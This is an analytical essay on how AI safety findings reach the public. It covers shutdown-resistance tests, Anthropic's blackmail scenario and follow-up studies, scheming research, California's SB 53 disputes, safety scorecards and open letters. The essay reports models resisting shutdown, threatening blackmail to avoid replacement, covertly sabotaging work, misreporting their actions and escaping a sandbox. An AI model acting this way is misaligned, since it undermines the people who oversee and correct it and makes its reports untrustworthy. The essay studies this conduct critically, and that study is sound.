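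A commenter on Google DeepMind's post argued that the team had overlooked the result's importance as an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to avoid being switched off. The models had acted on that reason, and although explicit instructions had outweighed it, developers cannot write instructions for every case. A team member replied that the test was evidence only of a motive to finish the present task, which is much narrower than a general drive to survive. The commenter saw no real difference, because a more capable model could apply the same reasoning to more tasks. They agreed on what the models had done but disagreed about what more capable models would do, which the 2025 results cannot settle.

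### The blackmail scenario

Two days before Palisade's thread, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with a 120-page system card. In one set of tests, Anthropic made the model an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. In the system prompt, Anthropic asked the model to think about how its actions would affect its goals in the long run. The model often responded by threatening to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

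The well-known figure of 84% applies only when the emails state that the replacement is more capable and shares the model's values. Anthropic reported a higher rate, but did not give the number, when the emails implied that the replacement had different values. Citing the 84% without its condition therefore makes the result look slightly milder than it was.

Anthropic designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. When it had other options, the model strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. Anthropic also wrote that the model's extreme behaviours did not seem to reflect how it tends to act in ordinary contexts, and it did not consider them a major new risk.

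Most early reports said that the setting was fictional, at least in the text. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) mentioned the fictional emails. Nolan's *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair* (2025) called the scenario a fictional test in the summary, though not in the headline. eWeek's *New AI Model Threatens Blackmail After Implication It Might Be Replaced* also correctly stated the condition for the 84% figure.

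PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* put the 84% in its headline without any condition. The headline also quoted an outside researcher's finding that "it" used strategic deception more than any other model the researcher's group had studied. That group, the testing organisation Apollo Research, had examined an early version of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic wrote that it had not yet corrected that version's severe tendency to obey harmful system prompts. The headline therefore attributed the results of two versions to one model.

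Five days after the launch, Goldman defended in Fortune Anthropic's decision to disclose the test. She reported a backlash on social media, including from people who said such results made them distrust the company, and worried that the backlash would lead other developers to publish less.

### The same result, nine months later

Anthropic soon followed the system card with a larger study, *Agentic misalignment*, which put 16 models from several developers through a fuller version of the scenario and others like it. Green's *When AI Blackmail Goes Viral* reports that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 96% of runs in the standard version, and that an explicit instruction not to cause such harm cut a Claude model's rate from 96% to 37%. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick went from 0% to 12% after a small change to the scenario. These rates depend on both the model and the scenario, as Palisade's did.

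Daisy McGregor, Anthropic's UK policy chief, discussed the research in 2025 at the Sydney Dialogue, a security and technology conference. She said the model "could blackmail the engineer" if it had the opportunity. The host asked whether it had also been ready to kill someone, and McGregor said yes. In February 2026 the campaign group ControlAI posted a clip of the exchange on X. Green reports that it drew 3.7 million views there.

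NDTV (2026) called McGregor's remarks a "bombshell" and wrote that Claude "went rogue", threatened blackmail and planned the murder of an engineer. The murder claim combined the engineer from the system card with a killing from a separate scenario in the follow-up study. NDTV reported that the company's emails were fictional and that Anthropic had been stress-testing its models, but someone who watched only the clip would not have learned either fact.

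The alarm was also out of date. Anthropic had by then released Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had a blackmail rate near zero in this kind of test. The clip was accurate news about a recent model when McGregor's audience heard it in 2025, but by 2026 that model was no longer recent. People sharing a short video can easily leave out the date of a test, which is also one of its conditions.

Some of this attention was intended. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, quoted a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team who had told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the exercise was meant to give policymakers "results that are visceral enough to land with people". An experiment can serve that purpose and still be sound, but people remember a vivid scenario more easily than its conditions. Its designers therefore have good reason to expect people to repeat the scenario without mentioning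 the conditions.

### The comparison with ape language

In July 2025, twelve researchers at the UK AI Security Institute criticised this whole line of work in *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025). They examined studies of "scheming", which they defined as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals, and compared the field to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Those earlier researchers had celebrated striking moments, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" at the sight of a swan. When the psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

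Summerfield and colleagues objected to the reliance on anecdotes. They cited a story from GPT-4's system card, in which the model lied to a worker hired online to solve a visual puzzle meant to keep out bots. People who repeated the story often left out that a researcher had suggested hiring the worker and had browsed the web for the model. Summerfield and colleagues also complained that much of the research appeared in blog posts and social media threads, without peer review.

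This fits the way both demonstrations reached the public better than it fits the data. Palisade announced its results on X, but it reported counts from 100 runs per model and later released its code and transcripts. Anthropic gave a percentage for the blackmail scenario but no number of runs, and said only that earlier models blackmailed in a "noticeable fraction" of cases. Anthropic's report is more than an anecdote, but outsiders cannot use it to calculate the uncertainty or compare the models.

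The objection about missing controls is stronger. Summerfield and colleagues argued that many studies show only that a model sometimes behaves imperfectly, and do not rule out ordinary explanations such as confusion or obedience. In their example, a researcher tells a model to recommend one dessert but also tells it that another is better. Nobody would consider the model a threat to humanity for wavering between the two, but a test that combines a task with an order to shut down has the same structure.

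Palisade usefully compared results with and without the instruction, but it did not separate the shutdown from the unfinished task. When Google DeepMind separated them, the resistance disappeared, as the critics would have predicted. Anthropic varied the replacement's values, but its system card gave no rate for a version with ethical options or for one without the prompt about long-term consequences. Readers therefore cannot tell from the 84% rate how much each of these features contributed.

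On theory, the critics wrote that the field had not agreed on what would count as evidence of scheming, as distinct from following instructions or playing a role. The behaviour was undesirable in both cases, but neither is a clear example of scheming, which has to be covert. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 nearly always described its extreme actions openly. Palisade's models sometimes gave false accounts of what they had done, but they often admitted the sabotage and said they had done it to finish the task.

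Summerfield and colleagues also criticised the scenarios as contrived. They cited Anthropic's follow-up study, whose authors, they said, "admit" in supplementary material that the set-up ruled out other ways of reaching the goal. A researcher who had worked on that study and three of the other criticised papers replied that the study's discussion had presented the artificial set-up prominently. The same defence holds for the system card, which states the model's two options just after the 84% figure.

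The final criticism concerns language that attributes beliefs and desires to models. The critics compared a model to an actor who can play a gangster without being one. The same researcher resisted this criticism most of the four. He thought that avoiding such words would make papers much harder for lay readers to follow, with almost no scientific gain. He also thought the comparison supported his side, because if a model plays a character with beliefs and aims, those words describe the character, which is what users deal with.

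He is right that "blackmail" is a fair word for a message that makes a threat and a demand. Words about motive are harder to justify. Tom's Hardware suggested that one "might even say" o3 was "life-loving", an explanation that Palisade's counts could not support. Researchers and reporters can avoid most of this problem by describing what the model did, what it had been told, and which explanations have been tested.

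Retellings of the critique were fairly accurate. QOSHE's *Is AI really plotting against us?* (2025), an excerpt from a Vox article, opened by describing a team "throwing cold water on these scary claims", but went on to explain that the critics were asking for more rigour because they took the risks seriously.

### The case for showing a failure early

The reply from Anthropic's side accepted much of the criticism about controls but argued that the need for them depends on the aim of the test. Researchers need controls to estimate how likely a model is to misbehave, because they can get almost any behaviour by asking for it. Controls matter less in red-teaming, where people deliberately look for failures in a safety process. One clear failure disproves the claim that a model always acts as its developer intends, and lets the developer start fixing the problem before anyone is hurt.

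Summerfield and colleagues conceded that early release of less thorough results is sometimes justified, because models improve so quickly that a study with every possible control might appear too late to matter. But they thought the field had put too much weight on speed. They also rejected the idea that a possible catastrophe justifies a lower standard of evidence, because weak research can damage the credibility of the whole field.

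Later work on the blackmail scenario gives the best support for early disclosure. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026) reported what Anthropic had learned about the cause. Nearly all of the relevant safety training for Claude 4 had consisted of ordinary chats without tools, and it did not carry over well when the model worked as an agent. The researchers think the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AI characters often do in fiction. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

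This is close to the critics' comparison with an actor, but an agent with access to real emails could do damage while playing a role as easily as while pursuing a stable goal.

Kutasov and colleagues then tried several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4, whose average rate of misbehaviour across three scenarios started at 22%.

- Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%.
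- Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons brought it down to about 3%.
- A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised people facing ethical dilemmas of their own, worked about as well, though it did not resemble the test.

The last result matters most for anyone who relies on published demonstrations, because training on near-copies of a test can stop the tested behaviour without fixing the wider problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had received such training and almost never blackmailed, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained this way. A good score on a famous scenario is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

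Newspapers also simplified this finding. Leistner (2026), in *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, reported the influence of fiction, but the headline omitted the gap in safety training. Siddell (2026), in *AI threatened to blackmail human user after turning evil*, opened with a model threatening "its human user" and mentioned the fictional company only afterwards.

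Outside researchers have found that newer models no longer take the harmful action in the published scenarios. *Agentic misalignment* was released with reusable materials, and *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a study of prompts for ethical reasoning, replicates its blackmail and corporate-espionage tests. The models clearly refused to commit espionage. Some answers to the blackmail scenario were cut off by a length limit, but all of those were heading towards a refusal. The study concludes that a real test now needs harder and less public scenarios.

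In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for examples of alarming behaviour. They invented workplaces in which a failure would plausibly cause harm, used an automated auditor to run models through them, and read the transcripts by hand. One co-author works at the UK AI Security Institute, whose researchers had written the critique a year earlier.

The new study addresses some of that critique. It reports 20 runs per model with confidence intervals and distinguishes models that acted without permission but disclosed it from those that hid it. In a scenario about sabotage at an AI laboratory, Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened secretly in 11 of 20 runs. One other model did so once, and the remaining ten never did.

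Lynch and colleagues warned readers not to treat these rates as a ranking. They had developed the scenario using a few models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, so another model's low score may mean only that nobody had found a version in which it would misbehave. With 20 runs, a score of zero is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%. Gemini raised the possibility of a test in 12 of its runs, and it secretly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8. The numbers are too small to show whether suspecting a test made a difference.

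More runs would narrow these intervals but would not show how often such situations arise outside the laboratory. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) instead searched transcripts that users had posted on X and identified 698 incidents related to scheming over six months. Public posts are a skewed sample, since people share what surprises them, and many of the incidents involved only part of what the paper defines as scheming. But the users had not set up these situations to provoke the behaviour, so the collection can show that something first seen in a staged test also happens in real use.

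## Complaints that a launch broke a company's own safety rules

Anyone can compare a company's safety framework with a new model's system card and look for a safeguard that the framework requires at the model's risk level but the card does not mention.

The critic then has to check that the rule covers this use of the model, and that the safeguard is really absent rather than just undescribed. After that, the critic can publish the finding, take it to a reporter or complain to a regulator. A small group can do all of this within days of a launch, because it only has to prove that the company broke a promise, not that the model is dangerous. Companies usually answer by disputing what the promise meant.

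### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises to assess the risks of their models and be open about how they did so. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. It published a short model card about three weeks later and a fuller account more than a month after the release.

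PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's London office on 30 June. On 29 August it released an open letter in which 60 UK parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had examined the model. It had earlier said the model card was missing because the March release was experimental, which is a weak excuse because the public could already use the model.

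The delay was easy to verify. But the commitments set no deadline for a model's report, so Google could deny breaking them, and nobody had the power to settle the dispute.

### What SB 53 requires

Some of these promises became legally binding in California on 1 January 2026, when the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill that would have required safety testing of some models before release. He then convened a working group to design a different policy, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

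The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. If their yearly revenue is above $500 million, developers of these models must publish a framework for reducing catastrophic risks, as the law firm O'Melveny explains. They must also follow it and may not mislead the public about their compliance. The state attorney general can seek civil penalties. The law lets each company decide most of what its framework contains.

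### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, five weeks after the law took effect. Sam Altman announced that it was the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2026) noted on launch day that OpenAI had promised not to release such a model without first putting safeguards in place. OpenAI had done much of this by training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring conversations and requiring some users to verify their identity.

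According to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, a High rating also triggers "safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment", which should catch a model that deceives its developers or sabotages their work while the company is using it. The Midas Project, a watchdog, said that OpenAI appeared to have launched without these safeguards, and had therefore broken its framework and SB 53.

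Fortune published the allegation on 10 February. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance". Fortune then changed its headline to make clear that the company disputed the claim, according to an update to the article (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

OpenAI's defence relied on a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability.

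The Midas Project, a watchdog, has the better case on the wording. OpenAI conceded that the text could "give the impression" that the safeguards applied regardless of the model's autonomy, and promised to make its intended meaning clearer in future versions. If a company can add a condition to its rules on launch day, it can excuse almost any breach. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that helped draft SB 53, said he did not find the documents ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that even if they were ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

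OpenAI's reading makes sense as policy. Hacking skill alone would not lead a model to sabotage its developer's research, because the model would also need a tendency to do so and the ability to keep going without help. If OpenAI had written the condition into the framework a month earlier, critics could have disputed only whether the model met it.

Critics could still have disputed whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for this and relied on proxies, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. In the same system card, it said the model's performance in simulated network attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". US government testers had watched the model make progress on hard cyber tasks over tens of hours. This may fall short of what OpenAI meant by long-range autonomy, but the company had no settled threshold that anyone could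 check it against.

OpenAI also treated two uncertainties in opposite ways. It had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold for cybersecurity, but applied the High safeguards as a precaution because it could not rule this out. It could not reliably measure long-range autonomy either, but proceeded as if the model lacked that ability.

The company monitored its internal use of the model, but only after the fact. It wrote that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards. The company thus came close to conceding that the disputed safeguards were not in place, so the main remaining disagreement is about what the rule means.

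The complaint is much weaker as evidence of danger. Apollo Research tested a near-final version of the model and found low, though not zero, rates of covert deception. When told to attempt sabotage, the model scored 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Its propensity to misbehave had therefore changed little while its capability for sabotage had risen, and Apollo warned that this weakened any argument that the model is safe because it can't carry out sabotage.

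### What the state did

In February the attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing state law but could not confirm or deny an investigation. Its later public actions concerned July's Hugging Face incident. At the end of September, the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI and mentioned wider monitoring of the industry's compliance with state law.

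On 16 November the California Department of Justice sued OpenAI. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about its safeguards. The allegation resembles The Midas Project's, but the complaint's title page cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws rather than SB 53. Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* that OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. None of these steps settled whether the February launch had broken SB 53.

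The Midas Project's director, Tyler Johnston, returned to the issue in July. He told Nolan that the model behind the Hugging Face attack "clearly has long-range autonomy, so where are the safeguards now". After the attack, which involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, OpenAI could no longer use its February defence for the newer models, and it became much harder to dismiss the risk addressed by the disputed clause as theoretical. The attack does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex needed the safeguards.

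Johnston also thought that, on a plain reading, the new models reached the framework's "Critical" level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. He acknowledged, however, that the exploits used in the attack might not qualify, because the threshold refers to exploits "of all severity levels".

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

OpenAI had already subpoenaed Encode and The Midas Project in 2025. Calvin said a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a demand for his communications about SB 53 with California lawmakers, students and former OpenAI employees. Johnston said his organisation had to hand over all its communications with journalists, lawmakers, former employees and other advocacy groups. Both groups had criticised OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company, which regulators in California and Delaware were then considering.

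Calvin called the subpoenas intimidation. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that they were part of the company's lawsuit with Elon Musk, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Kwon said that Encode had sided with Musk in that case and that OpenAI wanted to know whether competitors were backing its critics. He added that having a sheriff deliver subpoenas is standard procedure. Calvin denied any link to Musk. Johnston wrote that he would gladly have answered "man I wish" if OpenAI had only asked whether Musk funded him.

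Kwon's explanation justifies questions about funding, but it does not obviously justify a demand for Calvin's correspondence with lawmakers about a safety bill. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, shared the company's suspicion of Musk but wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great". Whatever the motive, answering a broad legal demand takes time and lawyers, a heavy burden for a group as small as The Midas Project.

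The two sides also disagreed about OpenAI's lobbying. Calvin accused the company of trying to "gut" SB 53, while Kwon said it had only offered comments on harmonising the bill with other standards. *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), a letter OpenAI's global affairs chief sent to Newsom in August 2025, mainly asked California to accept compliance with those frameworks as compliance with state law. This would harmonise the rules, as Kwon said, but it could also relieve a company of separate duties to California, which was Calvin's objection.

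### Scorecards on a fixed schedule

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) measures nine companies against common standards twice a year, whereas a complaint about one launch measures a company against its own rules. For the summer 2026 edition, the institute gathered public evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a survey. Seven outside experts graded each company in six areas, from risk assessment to governance, using 37 indicators. Each expert decided how much weight to give the indicators, and the institute averaged the results.

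| Company | Overall grade, winter 2025 | Overall grade, summer 2026 | Score (maximum 4.3) | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
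| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 | F |

The letter grades are less precise than they look. On the usual US scale a C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02. If one of the seven experts had graded the company one step higher in every area, its average would have risen by about 0.04 and it would have kept its C+. The gap between Anthropic and Mistral is far too large to be the result of one reviewer's grades.

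The institute publishes its evidence but keeps the experts' individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how far the experts disagreed. Low grades may also partly reflect a failure to answer the survey, since taking part is itself an indicator and the four companies that did not answer took the bottom four places. Another indicator is whether the company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute had organised, so a company can lose marks just for disagreeing with the institute's policy aims.

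The panel also has ties to the disputes. One member, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode and was grading a company that had subpoenaed it. Averaging over seven people limits the effect of any one member, but a reader who sees only the word "independent" would not expect such ties.

### Keeping weak rules perfectly

Unlike a complaint about a broken promise, the index can record a company weakening its promises. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. Once a company has removed a pledge, later launches cannot break it. SB 53 allows such changes. Johnston described its requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", follow it and be honest about it.

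Such complaints give companies a reason to write vague rules. Watchdogs can check whether a developer kept to its rules if it sets a measurable threshold and names the safeguard it will use, but it is hard to show that a developer broke a promise to take "appropriate" measures. DeepSeek had published no framework by the time of the index, so nobody could accuse it of breaking one. The number of complaints against a company is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous its models are, and OpenAI may attract more complaints partly because it publishes so much.

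A law can have the same gaps. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but the Hugging Face attack did not qualify. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the requirement covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. The reports go to a state office, not the public. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told KQED he still considers it strong but that the work is not finished.

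In August OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Calvin welcomed the request, though he found OpenAI's account of its past support for the law "a little funny". An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) thought the change might help prevent a catastrophe and hinder OpenAI's competitors.

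## Open letters and protests timed to a launch

The organisers of an open letter write a short text, collect signatures from people whose judgement readers are likely to respect, and publish it when AI is already in the news. The letter relies on these signatures instead of new evidence. Readers who cannot assess a claim about self-improving AI can still see that a company's chief scientist has signed the letter.

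Each specific claim or demand gives some possible signers a reason to refuse, so organisers who want a long and varied list choose wording that people can accept for different reasons. They also time the letter to a launch or a stock-market listing, when reporters are already writing about the company and looking for someone to disagree with it.

### The pause letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* is dated 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It also called for more regulation, independent audits before training and public money for safety research. The dangers it listed ranged from AI-generated propaganda and lost jobs to a society-wide loss of control. Its evidence of how fast AI was advancing came from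 other people's work, including a paper on early experiments with GPT-4.

When Kahn (2023) reported the letter in Fortune on 29 March, it had more than 1,100 signatures, including those of Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies. Later counts range from more than 30,000 to more than 50,000. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, write that the institute had approached hundreds of researchers and industry figures weeks before publication, so the outreach must have begun around the time of GPT-4's launch or earlier.

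Some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers who study AI's present harms. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, and others called the letter sensationalist and said it promoted a science-fiction scenario over problems AI was already causing. Sam Altman said the letter lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed, and that an earlier version had wrongly claimed OpenAI was training GPT-5. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, thought the letter was too weak and wanted an indefinite halt.

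The pause the letter called for never happened. Gizmodo noted in 2026 that no firm policy had followed, and that Musk had launched his own AI company a few months after signing. It also credited the letter with doing much to start the public conversation about AI risk.

### Why experts signed

Struckman and Kupiec wanted to know whether the experts agreed with what they had signed. For a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, they emailed the first hundred signers with public addresses and nearly every early signer at the university. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signers.

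Almost none of the 37 signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and many did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter described. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, who directs AI research at Northeastern University, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. Another signatory had not read the whole letter.

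The signers did agree that AI companies were moving too fast, and they signed to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Signers worried about misinformation, unhealthy attachment to chatbots, job losses, concentrated power and environmental damage, among other things. Gebru and the other critics had a fair point about the letter's emphasis, but many signers shared their concern about more immediate harms.

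The sample is too small and self-selected to show what share of signers had such reservations. People with doubts may have been especially keen to explain themselves. But a few clear cases show that a signature, even an expert's, does not imply agreement with the text.

Most signers wanted attention and got it, so the letter did fairly well by their standard, but it failed to achieve its stated aim. Organisers can therefore call almost any widely reported letter a success unless they say beforehand what result they want.

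### One sentence with no request

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a 22-word sentence that called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, then an AI researcher at the University of Cambridge, had proposed the one-sentence form to draw broader agreement.

The new statement won the signatures of Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, though the pause letter had asked their companies to stop work only two months earlier. It set no deadline and did not ask any company to do anything, so they could sign it and keep working as before. Critics suspected a public-relations exercise, or an attempt to shape regulation in the companies' favour. Time noted that nobody from Meta had signed.

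The text mentions only extinction, but Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said it also covered near-term risks such as cyberattacks and misinformation. He may have intended that, but the signatures don't show support for it, because the signers endorsed a sentence that mentions neither.

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute again made a specific demand, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely, and strong public support. More than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety, but none of the leading companies stopped developing it.

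### Pacing the Frontier

At publication, 1,134 employees of AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026 (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI research.

The statement's central claim is that AI capabilities could soon accelerate beyond human understanding or control. Its only evidence is that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. That belief is informative because many of the signers work with unreleased models. Fortune (2026) named Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signers. But the signers published no measurements, so outsiders could not check how close the companies were to doing so.

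The statement appeared less than three weeks after the general release of GPT-5.6, but Peter Wildeford, a commentator quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026), connected the statement with the Hugging Face attack, which had been in the news the week before. Its text mentions neither event.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The Decoder reported that two non-profits had helped organise the statement. One was Encode, the advocacy group that OpenAI had subpoenaed the year before. The statement is therefore good evidence that people on opposite sides of other disputes wanted the option of slowing down, though it is poor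 evidence of an employee revolt.

Mowshowitz, who supported the statement, explained how its wording had made this possible. Signers called for preparation without having to agree that it was time to slow down. "Pacing" was also a new word, without the associations of "pause" and "shutdown". And the text did not describe how bad the worst outcome might be.

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction from AI, objected to that last choice, arguing that "emerging risks" would make readers think of models breaking out of test environments, while many signers meant the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate and thought the extra signatures justified it. But the ambiguity weakens the statement as a warning about near-term risk, because a policymaker cannot tell which danger over a thousand experts had in mind.

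The signers' comments show that people with different views could accept the wording. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". Vie McCoy, also of OpenAI, signed but opposed a stop and promised to fight any permanent pause.

The statement's effect is hard to judge because Altman did not say that it had prompted his talks at the White House, and preparations for a slowdown would be much less visible than a pause.

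### The statement against Anthropic

*The MisAnthropic Statement* appeared on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. OpenAI had launched GPT-6.2 Astra a day earlier, but the organisers timed the statement to Anthropic's listing, when investors would be deciding how far to trust the company. The statement says that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", uses safety as branding, has weakened its pledges and has lobbied for self-serving rules. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

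The statement cites no evidence. The Center for AI Safety makes the supporting case in a separate announcement, which Constantin (2026) summarises in *‘Not a safe AI company’*. The center says that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, in February dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, and has lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

These claims are about conduct, so readers can check them without testing a model. The claim about pausing is well supported, since the Future of Life Institute's index recorded the same change. But the index also recorded similar retreats by three rivals and gave Anthropic its highest grade. The institute's chair and president both signed the statement. Their position is consistent if "not safe" means below an acceptable standard, but readers could easily take it to mean less safe than competitors. The organisers singled out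 Anthropic because it alone presents itself as a safety company.

The signers included the psychologist Steven Pinker, three Fields medallists, and campaigners from PauseAI, ControlAI and The Midas Project. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement for building AI as fast as possible, also signed. They could all agree partly because the statement they signed accuses Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation", which people who want stricter laws and people who want hardly any can both object to. In its own announcement, the center instead accuses Anthropic of weakening safety bills.

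The Center for AI Safety also described its own role in two ways. In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), it wrote that it had "joined" a coalition. Six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in the center's newsletter, *AISN #86*, that the center had led the statement. The later description fits better with the statement's website, which lists the center's email addresses as contacts. A broad coalition is more persuasive than one organisation's campaign, so readers should know who started it.

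An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan (*Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, 2026) that the company had sought "a race to the top on safety" and remained true to its vision. In the quoted reply, the spokesperson does not mention the dropped pledges or the lobbying.

According to Frank (2026), in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*, the statement had about 430 signatures by the evening of 19 November and more than 1,000 by 24 November. It did not stop the listing, which raised a record sum of more than $81 billion. Anthropic's value reached about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day and later fell towards $1 trillion, though nothing connects that fall to the statement.

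### What a count of signatures measures

A signature count shows how many people were willing to be associated with a text. To judge how common a view is, readers also need to know how many people had the chance to sign. Mowshowitz reproduces a rough calculation for *Pacing the Frontier* on the evening of its release, using staff numbers from LinkedIn.

| Employer | Share who signed | Signatures | Staff |
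|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

Google DeepMind's share is probably too high, because some of the signers worked in other parts of Google. Staff who did not sign may have disagreed with the statement, never seen it, or feared for their jobs. A random survey of employees could distinguish these groups, which the list cannot do because it records only supporters.

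Employees who criticise their employer in public take a risk, which also makes their signatures more convincing. Here the companies approved, and Anthropic's chief executive had signed too. Even so, a copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved that day in *Pacing the Frontier* shows that 267 of the 1,134 signers withheld their names. Readers learn only where these people work, whereas a reporter who quotes an anonymous employee can at least check that person's identity.

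Large numbers also add less information than they seem to, because signers read the same research and talk to each other. Suppose that *n* people each estimate a risk, that their estimates are equally reliable, and that any two people's errors have a correlation of *r*. Their average is then as reliable as that of this many independent people:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

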